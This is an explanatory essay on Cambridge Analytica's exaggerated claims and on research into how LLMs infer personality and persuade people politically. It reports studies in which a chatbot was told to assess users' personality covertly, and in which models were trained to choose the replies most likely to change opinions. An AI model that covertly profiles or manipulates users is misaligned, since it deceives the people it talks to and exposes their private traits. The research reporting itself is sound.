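# Lessons from Cambridge Analytica for judging the risk of AI persuasion

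## What Cambridge Analytica claimed and what investigators found

Cambridge Analytica was a British political consultancy that sold data analysis and targeted advertising to election campaigns between 2013 and 2018. Its executives said they could predict the personality of every adult in the United States from personal data and use the predictions to decide what to tell each voter. Two Republican candidates for president in 2016, Ted Cruz and Donald Trump, hired the firm. After Trump won, regulators, legislators and journalists investigated what it had done. They found serious misuse of data, fairly ordinary methods and a good deal of exaggeration, but no one measured whether the work changed any votes.

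Large language models (LLMs) are AI systems, trained on text, that can write messages and hold conversations. Forecasts that LLMs will sway elections resemble Cambridge Analytica's exaggerated sales pitch that software and personal data could move enough voters to decide a result. Whether that exaggeration is a reason to doubt the forecasts depends on what limited the company's influence and whether LLMs face the same obstacle.

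### The company and its collapse

Cambridge Analytica grew out of SCL Group, a London firm that had worked on military and election communications since the 1990s. SCL executives founded the new company in 2013, with Alexander Nix as chief executive and the family of the American hedge fund manager Robert Mercer among the investors. The group came to do most of its business as Cambridge Analytica. Ted Cruz's presidential campaign was an early and large client. The magazine Mother Jones put the campaign's payments at $4.4 million before the first contest of the 2016 primaries.

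In June 2014 SCL's elections arm signed a contract for data from Global Science Research (GSR), a company that the Cambridge University psychologist Aleksandr Kogan had set up for the purpose. About 300,000 people used Kogan's Facebook app, a personality quiz that also collected data on their friends, most of whom had never used it. Facebook later estimated that the app had accessed the data of up to 87 million people worldwide. SCL eventually received data on about 30 million registered American voters.

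The Guardian reported on the arrangement in December 2015, to limited effect. The scandal broke in March 2018, when The Observer and The New York Times published accounts of the Facebook data and Channel 4 News broadcast secret recordings of Nix and his colleagues talking to a reporter who posed as a client. The board suspended Nix. On 2 May the company announced insolvency proceedings and an immediate end to all operations (Cambridge Analytica, 2018). The newspaper Dawn reported that the directors blamed a "siege of media coverage" for driving away nearly all the company's customers and suppliers. According to the AP news agency, Britain's Insolvency Service later banned Nix from running companies for seven years for letting SCL Elections and connected firms market potentially unethical services.

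The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, was one of the investigators. Its staff reviewed 42 laptops and computers, 31 servers, 700 terabytes of data and more than 300,000 documents. Elizabeth Denham, then Information Commissioner, reported the results to a parliamentary committee in a letter of 2 October 2020 (ICO, 2020). Her findings relate to what the company had advertised about how much data it held, how special its methods were, and how far it could influence voters.

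### The quantity of data

In its marketing material, SCL promised "Over 5,000 data points per individual on 230 million adult Americans." A data point is one recorded fact about a person, such as an age, a car or a page liked on Facebook. Denham wrote that the figure "may have been an exaggeration" and listed some of the datasets the company held in September 2015. Five of the entries include both the number of data points per person and the number of people, so we can check the claim against them.

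| Dataset | Data points per person | People covered | Total data points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter files (L2 and DataTrust) | about 50 | 160 million | 8 billion |
| Consumer data (Acxiom and Infogroup) | about 500 | 160 million | 80 billion |
| Consumer data (DataTrust) | 3,000 | 100 million | 300 billion |
| Psychographic inventories | 10 | 30 million | 0.3 billion |
| Facebook likes | 570 | 30 million | 17 billion |

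Someone who appeared in all five files would have had 50 + 500 + 3,000 + 10 + 570 = 4,130 data points, 870 short of 5,000. At most 30 million people could have appeared in all five, because the two smallest files covered no more than that. A voter who appeared only in the voter files and the Acxiom and Infogroup data had about 550. None of the five files covered more than 160 million people, 70 million fewer than advertised.

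The five files also held too few facts in total to support the claim of five thousand about each of 230 million adults. That would require 1.15 trillion facts. The files held about 405 billion, a little over a third of that, or an average of roughly 1,760 per adult.

These sums are only a check on the claim, because Denham said her office did not have a complete inventory. Other entries on her list gave no count per person, including in-depth surveys of 80,000 people and a map of friendships between 30 million Facebook users. If the company counted every friendship as a data point, some people's totals would rise. The term "data point" is also loose. Elsewhere in the letter, Denham mentioned an estimate of "over 130 billion" purchased data points, which is hard to reconcile with the size of the commercial files on her list. The company may well have held more than 5,000 data points on some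 people, but it is much harder to see how it could have held that many on each of 230 million.

The Facebook material that caused the scandal, consisting of likes and psychographic inventories (sets of personality scores), made up about 4 per cent of the data points in the five files. That fits Nix's evidence to MPs on the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee in June 2018, when he described the GSR data as a very small component of a larger dataset. But volume is a poor guide to value, because a single fact such as party registration can be more useful to a campaign than hundreds of facts about shopping. Cambridge Analytica also based its pitch on the claim that personality data was especially valuable.

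### The methods

Before the 2016 election, Nix told reporters that his firm had a model able to "determine the personality of every single adult in the United States of America", according to an article carried by Central Maine. The firm offered psychographic profiles, which are sets of predicted personality traits that a campaign uses to decide what to say to someone. In February 2018 he told MPs that the company could not mock up sample advertisements for a prospective client, as an ordinary agency would, because its communications were "rooted in data and in science". A little later in the hearing, he also said that the work was no different from what the rest of the advertising industry was doing (Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2018).

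The ICO's technical staff supported the more modest description. SCL's analysts had downloaded free, open-source software libraries containing well-established algorithms. They tried several kinds of model on each dataset and kept whichever predicted best, which is routine in data science. The ICO staff saw no proprietary technology or processes. They also read internal messages in which employees doubted the accuracy and reliability of the processing and worried about the gap between it and the company's public claims. Denham thought the personality predictions were likely to be much less accurate for new people than for those whose data had trained the models.

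Standard tools can still produce useful results, and most modern campaigns rely on them. In *Behind Cambridge Analytica lay a bigger threat to our democracy*, Cobbe (2020) called the company's pitch "snake oil" and added that parties around the world had been doing the same kind of work for years. The ICO's finding rules out a secret technique at Cambridge Analytica, but it doesn't establish how well the ordinary techniques worked.

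It is also unclear how much the company used personality profiles at all. The New York Times reported in March 2017 that executives had conceded they never used psychographics in the Trump campaign. But Denham recovered evidence suggesting that the firm had applied similar models, based partly on predicted personality traits, to data from the Republican National Committee. The two accounts do not quite contradict each other, because the firm could have scored people with these models without using the scores to choose advertisements.

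### The influence on voters

The company's boldest claims were about its results, and they changed with the audience. Channel 4 News' *Exposed* (2018) broadcast recordings in which Nix said the company "ran all the digital campaign" for Trump, and the television campaign as well. Executives told the undercover reporter that their data and research had allowed Trump to win by 40,000 votes in three states. When the programme aired, a company spokesman said Cambridge Analytica had never claimed to have won the election for Trump and called the idea "patently absurd".

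The company's account of its role in Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union shifted in a similar way. A magazine article under Nix's name in February 2016 said the firm had already "helped supercharge" the social media campaign of Leave.EU, one of the groups campaigning to leave. Two years later, Nix told MPs that an overzealous public relations consultant had drafted the statement before any work began, and that no work, paid or unpaid, had followed. Denham found that the firm had done some work, a limited analysis of membership data from the UK Independence Party, but had not used the GSR data, which related to American voters.

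By June 2018 Nix was describing Cambridge Analytica to MPs as "a very small advertising agency" that spent most of its time selling toothpaste and cars. He admitted to "exaggeration and hyperbole" in the Channel 4 meetings. The seized files are better evidence than either account, because Nix had reason to exaggerate what his firm could do to a prospective client and to understate it to a parliamentary inquiry.

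Those files were inconclusive about how the Facebook data was used. ICO staff found that SCL matched the GSR records to its existing database by name, date of birth and location, computed scores for partisanship and other traits, and used the scores to find clusters of similar people whom a campaign might target with advertising. Denham wrote that her office could not determine from the digital evidence whether any specific GSR data was used in any specific part of a campaign. She understood that at least some of it had been used in political campaigning, and she "suspected" that this included the 2016 presidential election.

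People who worked in American campaigns were mostly dismissive of Cambridge Analytica's claims. BuzzFeed News' *The Truth About The Trump Data Team* quoted former campaign staff, former employees and Republican digital strategists who did not believe the firm's techniques had helped Trump win. Operatives from both parties told Euronews (2018) that they saw little evidence the techniques worked, and that the firm had offered little that was more valuable than the basic voter files the campaign could have bought elsewhere. These opinions are informed and consistent, but some came from competitors, and none was based on measuring how the advertisements affected voters.

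### Limits and misreadings of the Commissioner's letter

*Brexit Spin Masters Jump on Unconvincing Cambridge Analytica Conclusions* (Lucas, 2020) objected to the weight commentators put on Denham's letter. Ian Lucas, a former Labour MP, had served on the parliamentary sub-committee that investigated the affair. He pointed out that the ICO had promised the sub-committee a full report in April 2019 but sent a letter eighteen months later. Much of the letter dealt with AggregateIQ, a Canadian software firm that had worked for SCL and several pro-Brexit campaigns, and Lucas thought the ICO had accepted the firm's account too readily.

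MPs put some of the same complaints to Denham in January 2021 (Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2021). She answered that her office had already published three reports and that the letter completed them. Asked about evidence of a closer relationship between AggregateIQ and Cambridge Analytica, she offered the committee a private briefing. She also said that her job was to regulate data and that she had passed other matters to other agencies. The letter mentions further gaps, as some of the seized devices were damaged or encrypted and several senior figures declined to be interviewed.

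Denham's staff reconstructed the company's work to learn how it had processed personal data, whether someone could repeat the method, and what risks that would pose to the people whose data was involved. The most important limit of the reconstruction is that it did not test persuasion, so it could not have shown whether an advertisement changed anyone's mind.

Some readers nonetheless took the letter as an acquittal. Bicheno (2020) wrote in *UK Information Commissioner confirms Cambridge Analytica was a storm in a teacup* that people with a political agenda had manufactured the scandal. The International Institute of Communications headlined a news item "No evidence that Cambridge Analytica misused data". The trade publication ITPro used the word "ineffective" in its headline, though the ICO had not tested effectiveness. Lucas overstated the findings in the other direction, writing that the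 ICO had confirmed the use of unlawfully obtained Facebook data to support Trump's election. Denham had said only that she suspected it. The digital rights charity Open Rights Group described both camps at the time and thought the truth probably lay somewhere between them.

### Three separate questions

Much of the disagreement comes from failing to separate whether the company misused data, whether its system worked as advertised, and whether it changed votes. The evidence on each question is quite different.

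Investigators did find misuse of data. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) found in 2019 that Cambridge Analytica had used deceptive practices to harvest personal information from tens of millions of Facebook users. The ICO fined Facebook £500,000, and Denham wrote that SCL's own poor data practices would probably have brought further action had the company stayed in business. These findings hold whether or not the data proved useful. Briant, in *Report on Cambridge Analytica*, urged US senators to concentrate on the abuse of data and people, and warned that fetishizing the company's technology would only promote its power.

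Cambridge Analytica overstated what its system could do. The company held less data than it claimed, used software that anyone could download, and employed people who had doubts about the product.

Whether the company changed votes remains unknown. No one has demonstrated an effect, but neither that nor the company's exaggerated advertising proves that its work had none. To prove that, someone would have had to run a test capable of detecting an effect and then fail to detect one.

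A campaign can test whether its advertisements change votes by withholding them from a randomly chosen group of voters, sending them to everyone else, and comparing how the two groups vote. If the result showed that the advertisements changed the candidate's support by somewhere between a loss of two votes and a gain of two votes per thousand people, that would rule out a large effect but not a very small one. No such range exists for Cambridge Analytica's work in 2016. The public record is consistent with no effect, a modest effect, or even advertisements that put some voters off.

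The closeness of the election is poor evidence that Cambridge Analytica decided it. About 80,000 votes in three states made the difference, so the result would have changed if 40,000 people, in the right proportions in each state, had switched from Trump to his opponent. An influence far too small for anyone to notice afterwards could have been enough, but the same is true of many other things that happened during the campaign.

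### The steps of persuasion and how researchers measure them

Cambridge Analytica's pitch lumped together several tasks that can succeed or fail separately. A campaign has to collect data about people, infer something useful from it, and produce messages that can change minds. It may also try to match the message to the person. Targeting means choosing which people receive a message, while tailoring means changing the content to suit the recipient. Microtargeting combines the two, using personal data to aim at small groups or individuals. People then have to actually receive the message, which is called exposure. Finally, a change in attitude has to last until election day and affect what people do then.

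One weak step can limit a campaign's total effect, however strong the other steps are. If an advertisement raises support for a candidate by 2 percentage points among those who see it, and one voter in ten sees it, support in the whole electorate rises by about 0.2 points (0.1 × 2). Doubling the advertisement's effect on those who see it would raise that to 0.4 points, while showing the original to everyone would raise it to 2. Reach is the bottleneck in this example. An LLM that wrote much better messages would change little for a campaign whose bottleneck was something other than message quality.

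Researchers test these steps mainly with survey experiments and field experiments. In a survey experiment, they recruit participants, usually for pay, and randomly assign them to receive a persuasive message or conversation, or to a control group that receives something neutral or nothing. Then they question everyone. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so if their answers differ by more than chance would produce, the message caused the difference. The weakness is that participants have agreed to pay attention and often answer within minutes. A field experiment also assigns people at random, but in their ordinary lives or during a real campaign, where they can ignore the message and hear from the other side. It gives a better idea of what a campaign would achieve, but it tends to need far more people because the effects are often small and many of those assigned to receive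 a message never see it.

A percentage-point effect is the difference between the treated group and the control group, measured either as an average score or as a share of people. If average support for a policy on a scale from 0 to 100 is 50 in the control group and 53 in the treated group, the effect is 3 points. If 40 per cent of the control group and 43 per cent of the treated group intend to vote for a candidate, the effect is also 3 points. The first result could mean that everyone warmed slightly to the policy and nobody changed sides, so it does not translate directly into votes.

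A standard-deviation effect divides the difference by the normal spread of people's answers, which lets researchers compare studies that used different scales. If answers on a 0 to 100 scale have a standard deviation of 25, a shift of 3 points is 3 ÷ 25 = 0.12 standard deviations. On a 1 to 7 scale with a standard deviation of 1.5, a shift of 0.18 points is also 0.12 standard deviations. The conversion hides the original units, and the same shift in opinion looks larger among people who already agree with one another, because their answers are less spread out.

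## Collecting data and predicting traits

Cambridge Analytica had to estimate voters' personalities before it could tailor messages to them. Hardly any of the people in its database had taken a personality test, so the company predicted their traits from other data. LLMs can make similar predictions from ordinary writing, and a chatbot can also ask people about themselves.

### From a quiz to 30 million voters

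Aleksandr Kogan's app recorded its users' quiz answers and the Facebook pages they had liked. It also collected data on any friends whose privacy settings allowed it. Because Kogan had both likes and personality scores for the quiz takers, he could model how the two were related. He then used the model to estimate the personalities of the friends, who had not taken the quiz.

Facebook estimated that up to 87 million people were affected, or 290 for each of the app's roughly 300,000 users. SCL received data on 30 million American voters. Even if all the app's users had been among those voters, they would have made up only 1 per cent of the group, and the company would have had just a guess based on likes for each of the rest.

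In April 2014 Facebook restricted what apps could learn about users' friends, and in May it refused Kogan's request for extended access. But it let his app keep running through a grace period. According to the ICO, the first four batches of data, which SCL received in autumn 2014, covered about 2.1 million voters.

Once SCL had matched the data to its own files, a voter's record could include a name and address, commercial data, a predicted personality profile, and scores for party preference and how often the person voted. Analysts then used machine learning on the 30 million records to produce further scores for everyone in the database, including affinity with Facebook pages such as "the Bible" and "National Rifle Association". When the inputs were themselves predictions, any errors in them carried over into the new scores.

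Denham doubted that the models were accurate for new people. A common problem is that a model can learn coincidences. If several quiz takers who liked a certain band happened to be anxious, the model might predict anxiety in anyone who liked it. Denham gave no accuracy figure. Her staff found that SCL had discussed repeating Kogan's survey to get its own labelled examples and build its own models.

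### The accuracy of predictions from likes

Academic research gives a better idea of what was possible. *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013) reported that a model using Facebook likes correctly distinguished Democrats from Republicans in 85 per cent of cases.

Personality was harder to predict. Psychologists usually describe it with the "Big Five" traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They judge predictions by their correlation (r) with people's questionnaire scores, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The review *Toward Psychoinformatics* reports correlations of 0.29 to 0.43 for Kosinski's study. A correlation of 0.40 means the predictions account for 16 per cent (0.40 squared) of the variation in people's scores.

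Youyou and colleagues got a better result in 2015 with 86,220 volunteers. Their abstract, reprinted by MindBlog (2015), gives a correlation of 0.56 for predictions from likes and 0.49 for judgments by the volunteers' Facebook friends. A correlation of 0.56 leaves more than two thirds of the variation unexplained, although headlines presented the result as a computer knowing people better than their friends do.

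### The cost of weak prediction

A simple model shows how much of the benefit of tailoring remains when predictions are this weak. Suppose there are two kinds of people and two messages, and each message works better on a different kind. The matching message raises a person's support for a candidate by *m* points, and the other raises it by *u* points. A campaign that chooses by tossing a coin gives half of the people the matching message, for an average effect of (*m* + *u*) ÷ 2. Perfect matching would raise the average to *m*, a gain of (*m* − *u*) ÷ 2.

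Now suppose a classifier identifies each person's kind correctly with probability *p*. A share p of people get the matching message and the rest get the wrong one, so the average effect is pm + (1 − p)u. Subtracting the coin-toss result leaves a gain of (p − ½)(m − u). Dividing that by the gain from perfect matching gives:

share of the possible gain = 2p − 1

If the matching message is worth 3 points and the other 1 point, the results are as follows.

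| Accuracy (p) | Average effect | Gain over a coin toss | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 points | 0 | 0% |
| 0.6 | 2.2 points | 0.2 points | 20% |
| 0.75 | 2.5 points | 0.5 points | 50% |
| 0.9 | 2.8 points | 0.8 points | 80% |
| 1 | 3.0 points | 1.0 point | 100% |

A classifier that is right 60 per cent of the time achieves only a fifth of the gain from perfect matching, because each person who gets the wrong message cancels out the benefit of one who gets the right message.

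To apply this to personality, we must convert correlations into probabilities. Suppose the campaign divides people into the upper and lower halves on some trait, and that real and predicted scores together follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. The chance of putting someone in the correct half is ½ + arcsin(r) ÷ π, with the angle in radians. With a correlation of 0.40, p is 0.63 and the campaign achieves about 26 per cent of the possible gain. With Youyou's 0.56, p is 0.69 and it achieves about 38 per cent. Denham reported nothing to suggest that Cambridge Analytica's predictions were better than these.

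Comparing a classifier with a coin toss also overstates its usefulness, because a campaign with no personal data can send everyone the message that suits the larger group. If 70 per cent of voters belong to that group, 70 per cent of all voters will get the matching message, and a classifier that is right 70 per cent of the time will not increase that share.

### Inferring traits from ordinary writing

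Kogan needed thousands of quiz answers before he could predict personality traits. With an LLM, anyone can paste in a person's posts and ask for a personality rating, because the model learned associations between language and personality from its training text. Peters and Matz showed in 2024 that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could do this with Facebook status updates. Staab and colleagues had earlier used LLMs to infer personal attributes from public Reddit profiles with high accuracy.

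Predicting traits without labelled examples is much easier, but it has not reliably been more accurate. Marengo, Montag and Settanni (2025), in *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro two years of Facebook posts by each of 1,214 Italian users. Even after the researchers averaged many ratings from both models, the correlations with the users' own questionnaire answers ranged from 0.18 for neuroticism to 0.31 for openness. By the conversion above, that would capture between 12 and 20 per cent of the gain from perfect matching. The true figures may be somewhat higher, because the questionnaire had only two questions per trait, and noise in its scores lowers the correlations.

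Interviews gave even weaker results. Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models*, asked GPT-5 mini to rate 518 people from transcripts averaging nearly 3,000 words. The best correlation for any trait was 0.158, and for extraversion the ratings pointed slightly in the wrong direction. Older models had managed no more than 0.27 on the same set of interviews in Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025), *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*

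The 2026 results improved greatly when the researchers trained a model on labelled examples, as Kogan had. After GPT-4.1 mini was trained on about 400 of the interviews, its predictions for people outside the training set reached correlations of up to 0.72 for conscientiousness and 0.63 for agreeableness, though it still could not predict openness. A correlation of 0.72 would capture about half of the possible gain. If these results hold up, a campaign could now do with a few hundred questionnaires what Kogan attempted with many more.

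There are reasons to doubt that it will. The researchers tested the model on only about 100 people. They also pooled data from different groups, including firefighters, hospital patients and students, and these groups had answered different interview questions. If the groups differed in average personality, the model could have scored well partly by recognising which group someone belonged to, which would not help it predict traits in the general public.

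Other researchers have had more success without specially training a model. In *Assessing Personality Using Zero-Shot Generative AI Scoring of Brief Open-Ended Text*, Aidan Wright and colleagues had commercial LLMs rate the personalities of just over 160 people from video diaries and recordings of them saying whatever was on their minds. The ratings agreed with the participants' own at least as well as the usual benchmarks, which include ratings by people who know them. The University of Michigan's *Say what's on your mind, and AI can tell* said that AI might understand someone better than close friends and family do, but noted further down that the study had not tested AI against friends or family. People probably reveal more when they talk freely about their thoughts than when they describe a day at work, and campaigns seldom have recordings of voters talking this way.

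### Chat histories

Companies that run chatbots do have something close to it. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. Over a third of the messages contained personal information. The researchers removed every message in which they detected someone stating their age, gender, religion or similar facts, then used Llama 3.3, an open-weight model, to infer such facts from the rest.

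They scored the results with F1, a measure that runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both false alarms and missed cases. Llama scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age group. Its mistakes followed stereotypes. It tended to classify users who asked technical questions as male and users with modern interests as young, so it misclassified nearly half of the women as men and correctly identified none of the 59 users aged 45 or over. A campaign that relied on these guesses would keep sending the wrong message to the same kinds of people.

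Political preference was among the hardest things to infer. Llama scored only 0.52 when inferring from their conversations how 212 of the Indian users had voted in the 2024 general election, though it scored lower using the same people's Google searches (0.46) or YouTube viewing (0.29). Political views made up 1.5 per cent of the personal information in the conversations, so even a long conversation history may contain very little that bears directly on a vote.

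Chats also reveal some information about personality. For *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026) trained a small language model on 62,090 chats from 668 ChatGPT users to sort people into three levels of each trait. The model beat chance in several cases, and its accuracy for extraversion was 44 per cent above the baseline when the chats were about relationships and personal reflection. That is a relative improvement, so if the baseline were one in three, accuracy would rise to 48 per cent. In *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds*, Desmarais (2026) reported a best accuracy of 61 per cent and said that longer histories helped.

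### Asking, remembering and importing

Likes and old posts are fixed, but a chatbot can steer a conversation towards the information needed to predict someone's traits. Peters, Cerf and Matz (2024), in *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions*, measured how much difference this makes. They had 566 Americans each exchange 15 messages with a GPT-4 chatbot, then compared GPT-4's estimates of the participants' personalities with their results on a 60-question test.

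When the chatbot acted as an ordinary helpful assistant, the average correlation was 0.12. It rose to 0.22 when the researchers told the chatbot to get to know the person, and to 0.44 when they told it to assess their personality without revealing that it was doing so. In the matching model, the increase from 0.12 to 0.44 raises the share of the possible gain from about 7 per cent to 29 per cent. Participants did not find the covert assessment consistently less natural or pleasant than the friendly chat. GPT-4 is now an old model, but comparing the three instructions is still informative because the researchers used the same model for all of them.

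Asking can also make the personality score unnecessary. Cambridge Analytica might have predicted from a voter's likes that the voter was high in neuroticism, and then used that prediction to decide that they would respond to a message about crime. A chatbot can ask the voter what worries them about the election and address that worry directly, although people can lie or refuse to say.

ChatGPT can also save notes about a user and consult them in later chats. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 2,050 such notes from 80 users in the United States and Europe. For 96 per cent of the notes, they found no sign that the user had asked ChatGPT to remember anything, though they searched for words such as "remember" and could have missed requests worded differently. About half of the notes recorded something psychological, such as a goal, belief or fear. Unlike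 Kogan's scores, most of the notes (84 per cent) reflected what the user had told ChatGPT. Users can read and delete their notes.

A campaign could also put a voter's record into the LLM's instructions before a conversation starts. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, point out that LLMs can use unstructured data to personalise persuasive material. A canvasser's note that someone "cares about the hospital, hates phone calls" would have been awkward to fit into SCL's database, but an LLM can use it as written. The record may still be inaccurate, though, and an LLM given a wrong personality score may base a whole conversation on it.

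Chatbots could use some kinds of data that Cambridge Analytica never had. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) gave a chatbot live readings of people's heart rate and pupil size while it argued with them. People moved towards its position in 53 per cent of these conversations, compared with 26 per cent of those without the readings. There were only 24 participants. Along with the readings, the chatbot also received instructions to adapt its tone, so the experiment can't show how much the data itself contributed.

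### What is easier, and for whom

A campaign that has data about a person must still predict a trait from it and know which message works on people with that trait. The 2p − 1 formula assumes that the campaign already knows which message works. If it has only a probability *q* of matching the messages to the right kinds of people, the expected share of the possible gain becomes (2p − 1) × (2q − 1), because when the messages are the wrong way round, accurate predictions lead the campaign to send people the wrong one. With p = 0.9 and q = 0.75, the share is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 per cent. With p = 0.6 and the same q, it is 10 per cent.

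LLMs have made it much easier to predict traits, since a campaign can get a rating for anyone whose writing it has without first running a survey. The ratings are still often weak unless someone supplies labelled examples or lets the chatbot ask questions. LLMs have also made it easier to gather rich data, but mainly for whoever runs the chatbot. A campaign can't tell from a person's history alone which message will persuade them. Someone still has to try different messages on people and measure the results, as in 2016.

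Campaigns will probably find it harder to get people's conversations with chatbots than to interpret them. OpenAI, Google and other chatbot companies hold these conversations, much as Facebook held users' likes. Zaman and Garimella note that chat logs also reach researchers, public datasets and, increasingly, advertising systems, usually without names. SCL relied on names, dates of birth and locations to match Kogan's data to voters, so an anonymous log would be much less useful to a campaign, however much an LLM could infer from it. But a chatbot company that sells advertising could choose the audience for a campaign's ads itself, without giving the campaign any conversations. A campaign can also run its own chatbot and keep the conversations, but they will only cover voters who use the chatbot.

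## Writing messages and holding conversations

A campaign that has predicted a voter's personality still needs a message to send them. Cambridge Analytica's pitch implied a great many different messages, which people would have had to write. LLMs can write any number of messages cheaply and, unlike advertisements, can also reply to the reader.

### The cost of 960 advertisements

Suppose a campaign divides voters into a high half and a low half on each of the Big Five traits, which makes 2⁵ = 32 groups. To address each group on ten issues and compare three versions of each message, it would need 32 × 10 × 3 = 960 advertisements. A copywriter who finished ten a day would need 96 working days. Someone would also have to check every advertisement for factual errors, legal problems and anything that might embarrass the candidate.

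Testing the messages would cost even more. If opinions on a 0 to 100 scale have a standard deviation of 25, a researcher needs about 625 readers per message to measure their average opinion to within about 2 points. With that many readers, the standard error is 25 ÷ √625 = 1 point, and the usual margin is about two standard errors. Testing 960 messages would therefore take 600,000 readers with known personalities, plus any control groups. A campaign that skipped the tests would have to guess which message suited which group.

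Investigators learned much less about Cambridge Analytica's advertisements than about its data. Neither the ICO's letter nor the executives' accounts show the company writing a separate message for each personality type, let alone testing hundreds of messages. The figure of 960 is an illustration of the work the pitch implied.

### Messages written by LLMs

LLMs remove most of the work of writing messages. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) warned that generative AI combined with personality prediction could produce a "manipulation machine" that needed no human input. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024), GPT-4 received each participant's data in its instructions and wrote a message for that person on the spot, so the study needed no stock of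 finished advertisements.

In *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested whether larger models write more persuasive messages. They had 24 models write 720 messages of 150 to 250 words on ten American policy issues. In spring 2024 they recruited 25,982 US adults, who each read one message by a model, one by a human researcher, or none, and then gave their opinion of the policy. A message from a model of average size moved opinion by 5.8 percentage points.

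The strongest commercial models in the test, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, did not do significantly better than a model with 7 billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers, whose count is a common measure of size). None of the models did significantly better than the human researchers.

To find out why model size made so little difference, Hackenburg and colleagues scored the messages for length, readability, and moral and emotional language. They also scored whether each message completed the basic task, which meant being legible, staying on topic and arguing for the assigned side. Only this task score predicted how persuasive a model was. The weakest models failed at the task, while the best already had perfect scores and so could not become more persuasive by improving on it.

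The researchers' best-fitting curve predicts that a model ten times larger than the largest they tested would add less than 1 point, and one a hundred times larger would add about 1.25 points. A simpler curve, which they had chosen before collecting the data but which fitted somewhat worse, predicts a gain of about 2.9 points (1.26 × ln 10) for every tenfold increase in size.

### Why a conversation is different

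Someone who writes an advertisement has to guess what readers will doubt, and readers cannot ask about doubts the text doesn't address. A chatbot can answer objections as the person raises them. It can also drop an argument that is going badly, try another, and continue for as long as the person keeps replying.

Campaigns have always been able to hold conversations with voters through canvassers and telephone volunteers, but they need many of them. One million conversations of 14 minutes each would take about 233,000 hours, or a year's full-time work for some 130 people. Cambridge Analytica sold data and advertising, which could not supply that labour. At most, a canvasser could use a personality score to decide how to begin.

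Early evidence that conversation helps was mixed. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that interactive exchanges with an LLM were not clearly more persuasive than a generic message. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, Science, December 2025) then found that conversation was clearly more persuasive, in a much larger set of experiments in which 76,977 British adults had conversations with 19 LLMs about 707 political issues.

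Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, talked with a model instructed to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. They could stop after two turns and still be paid, but conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. A control group had no persuasive conversation. Some other participants read a 200-word message written by one of the models.

GPT-4o's static message moved opinion by 6.1 points, and conversation with it moved opinion by 2.9 points more. GPT-4.5's message moved opinion by 6.9 points, and conversation added 3.6. The paper gives the gains from conversation as 41 and 52 per cent, although GPT-4o's 2.94 points on a base of 6.1 is 48 per cent. The two static messages did little better than the 5.8 points from the 2024 experiment, despite coming from newer models, which fits the flatter of the two forecasts. This comparison is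 rough because the participants and issues were different.

It is less clear why conversation helped. Reading 200 words takes about a minute, while the conversations took nine minutes and contained far more text. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of answering someone from the effect of telling them more.

### Size, training and instructions

Hackenburg and colleagues also varied the models, their training and their instructions to measure how each affected persuasion. Across all the models, using ten times more computation in training was associated with 1.6 points more persuasion. The increase was 1.8 points among open models that the researchers had given identical conversational training, and 0.3 points (uncertainty range −1.2 to 1.9) among commercial models, which differ in many other ways.

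Differences in post-training could matter more than model size. Two versions of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025, differed by 3.5 points in a direct comparison, although the researchers believed they were the same size. A developer would need more than a hundred times as much computation to gain as much from size alone, according to the fitted curve. Outsiders cannot see what OpenAI changed between the two versions.

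The researchers also trained models to persuade. They first had models imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier experiment. This added 0.3 points, a gain that could have been chance. They then trained a separate model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change the other person's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to change the person's opinion most.

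This second method added 2.3 points to the open models' base of 7.3. According to the 2025 preprint of *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, it raised one model with only 8 billion parameters from about 6 points to about 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A group with little money could therefore build a chatbot as persuasive as a leading commercial model of the previous year, provided it had the training data. The method needs an unusual kind of data, records of what changed people's minds, whereas the files Denham listed at Cambridge Analytica recorded what people were like.

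The same method added only 0.6 points to commercial models' base of 9.8. The researchers suggest that these models' drafts are more alike, so there is less to choose between.

Instructions made a difference too. The researchers randomly assigned the models one of eight strategies. When they simply told a model to be as persuasive as it could, the average effect was 8.3 points, and when they told it to concentrate on facts and evidence, it was 10.6. The simple instruction worked better than two techniques that campaigners regard well: moral reframing, which means arguing from the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which means drawing out people's own experiences without judging them. Giving the model information about the person it was talking to added only 0.4 points on average.

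### Persuasion and accuracy

The most persuasive models made the largest number of checkable claims in their conversations. On average, each additional claim was associated with a further 0.3 points of persuasion. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when its instructions emphasised facts, and fewer than 10 otherwise. Across all conditions, the number of claims accounted for 44 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect. The researchers randomised the models and instructions but not the number of claims, so some other quality of fact-heavy conversations may explain part of the effect.

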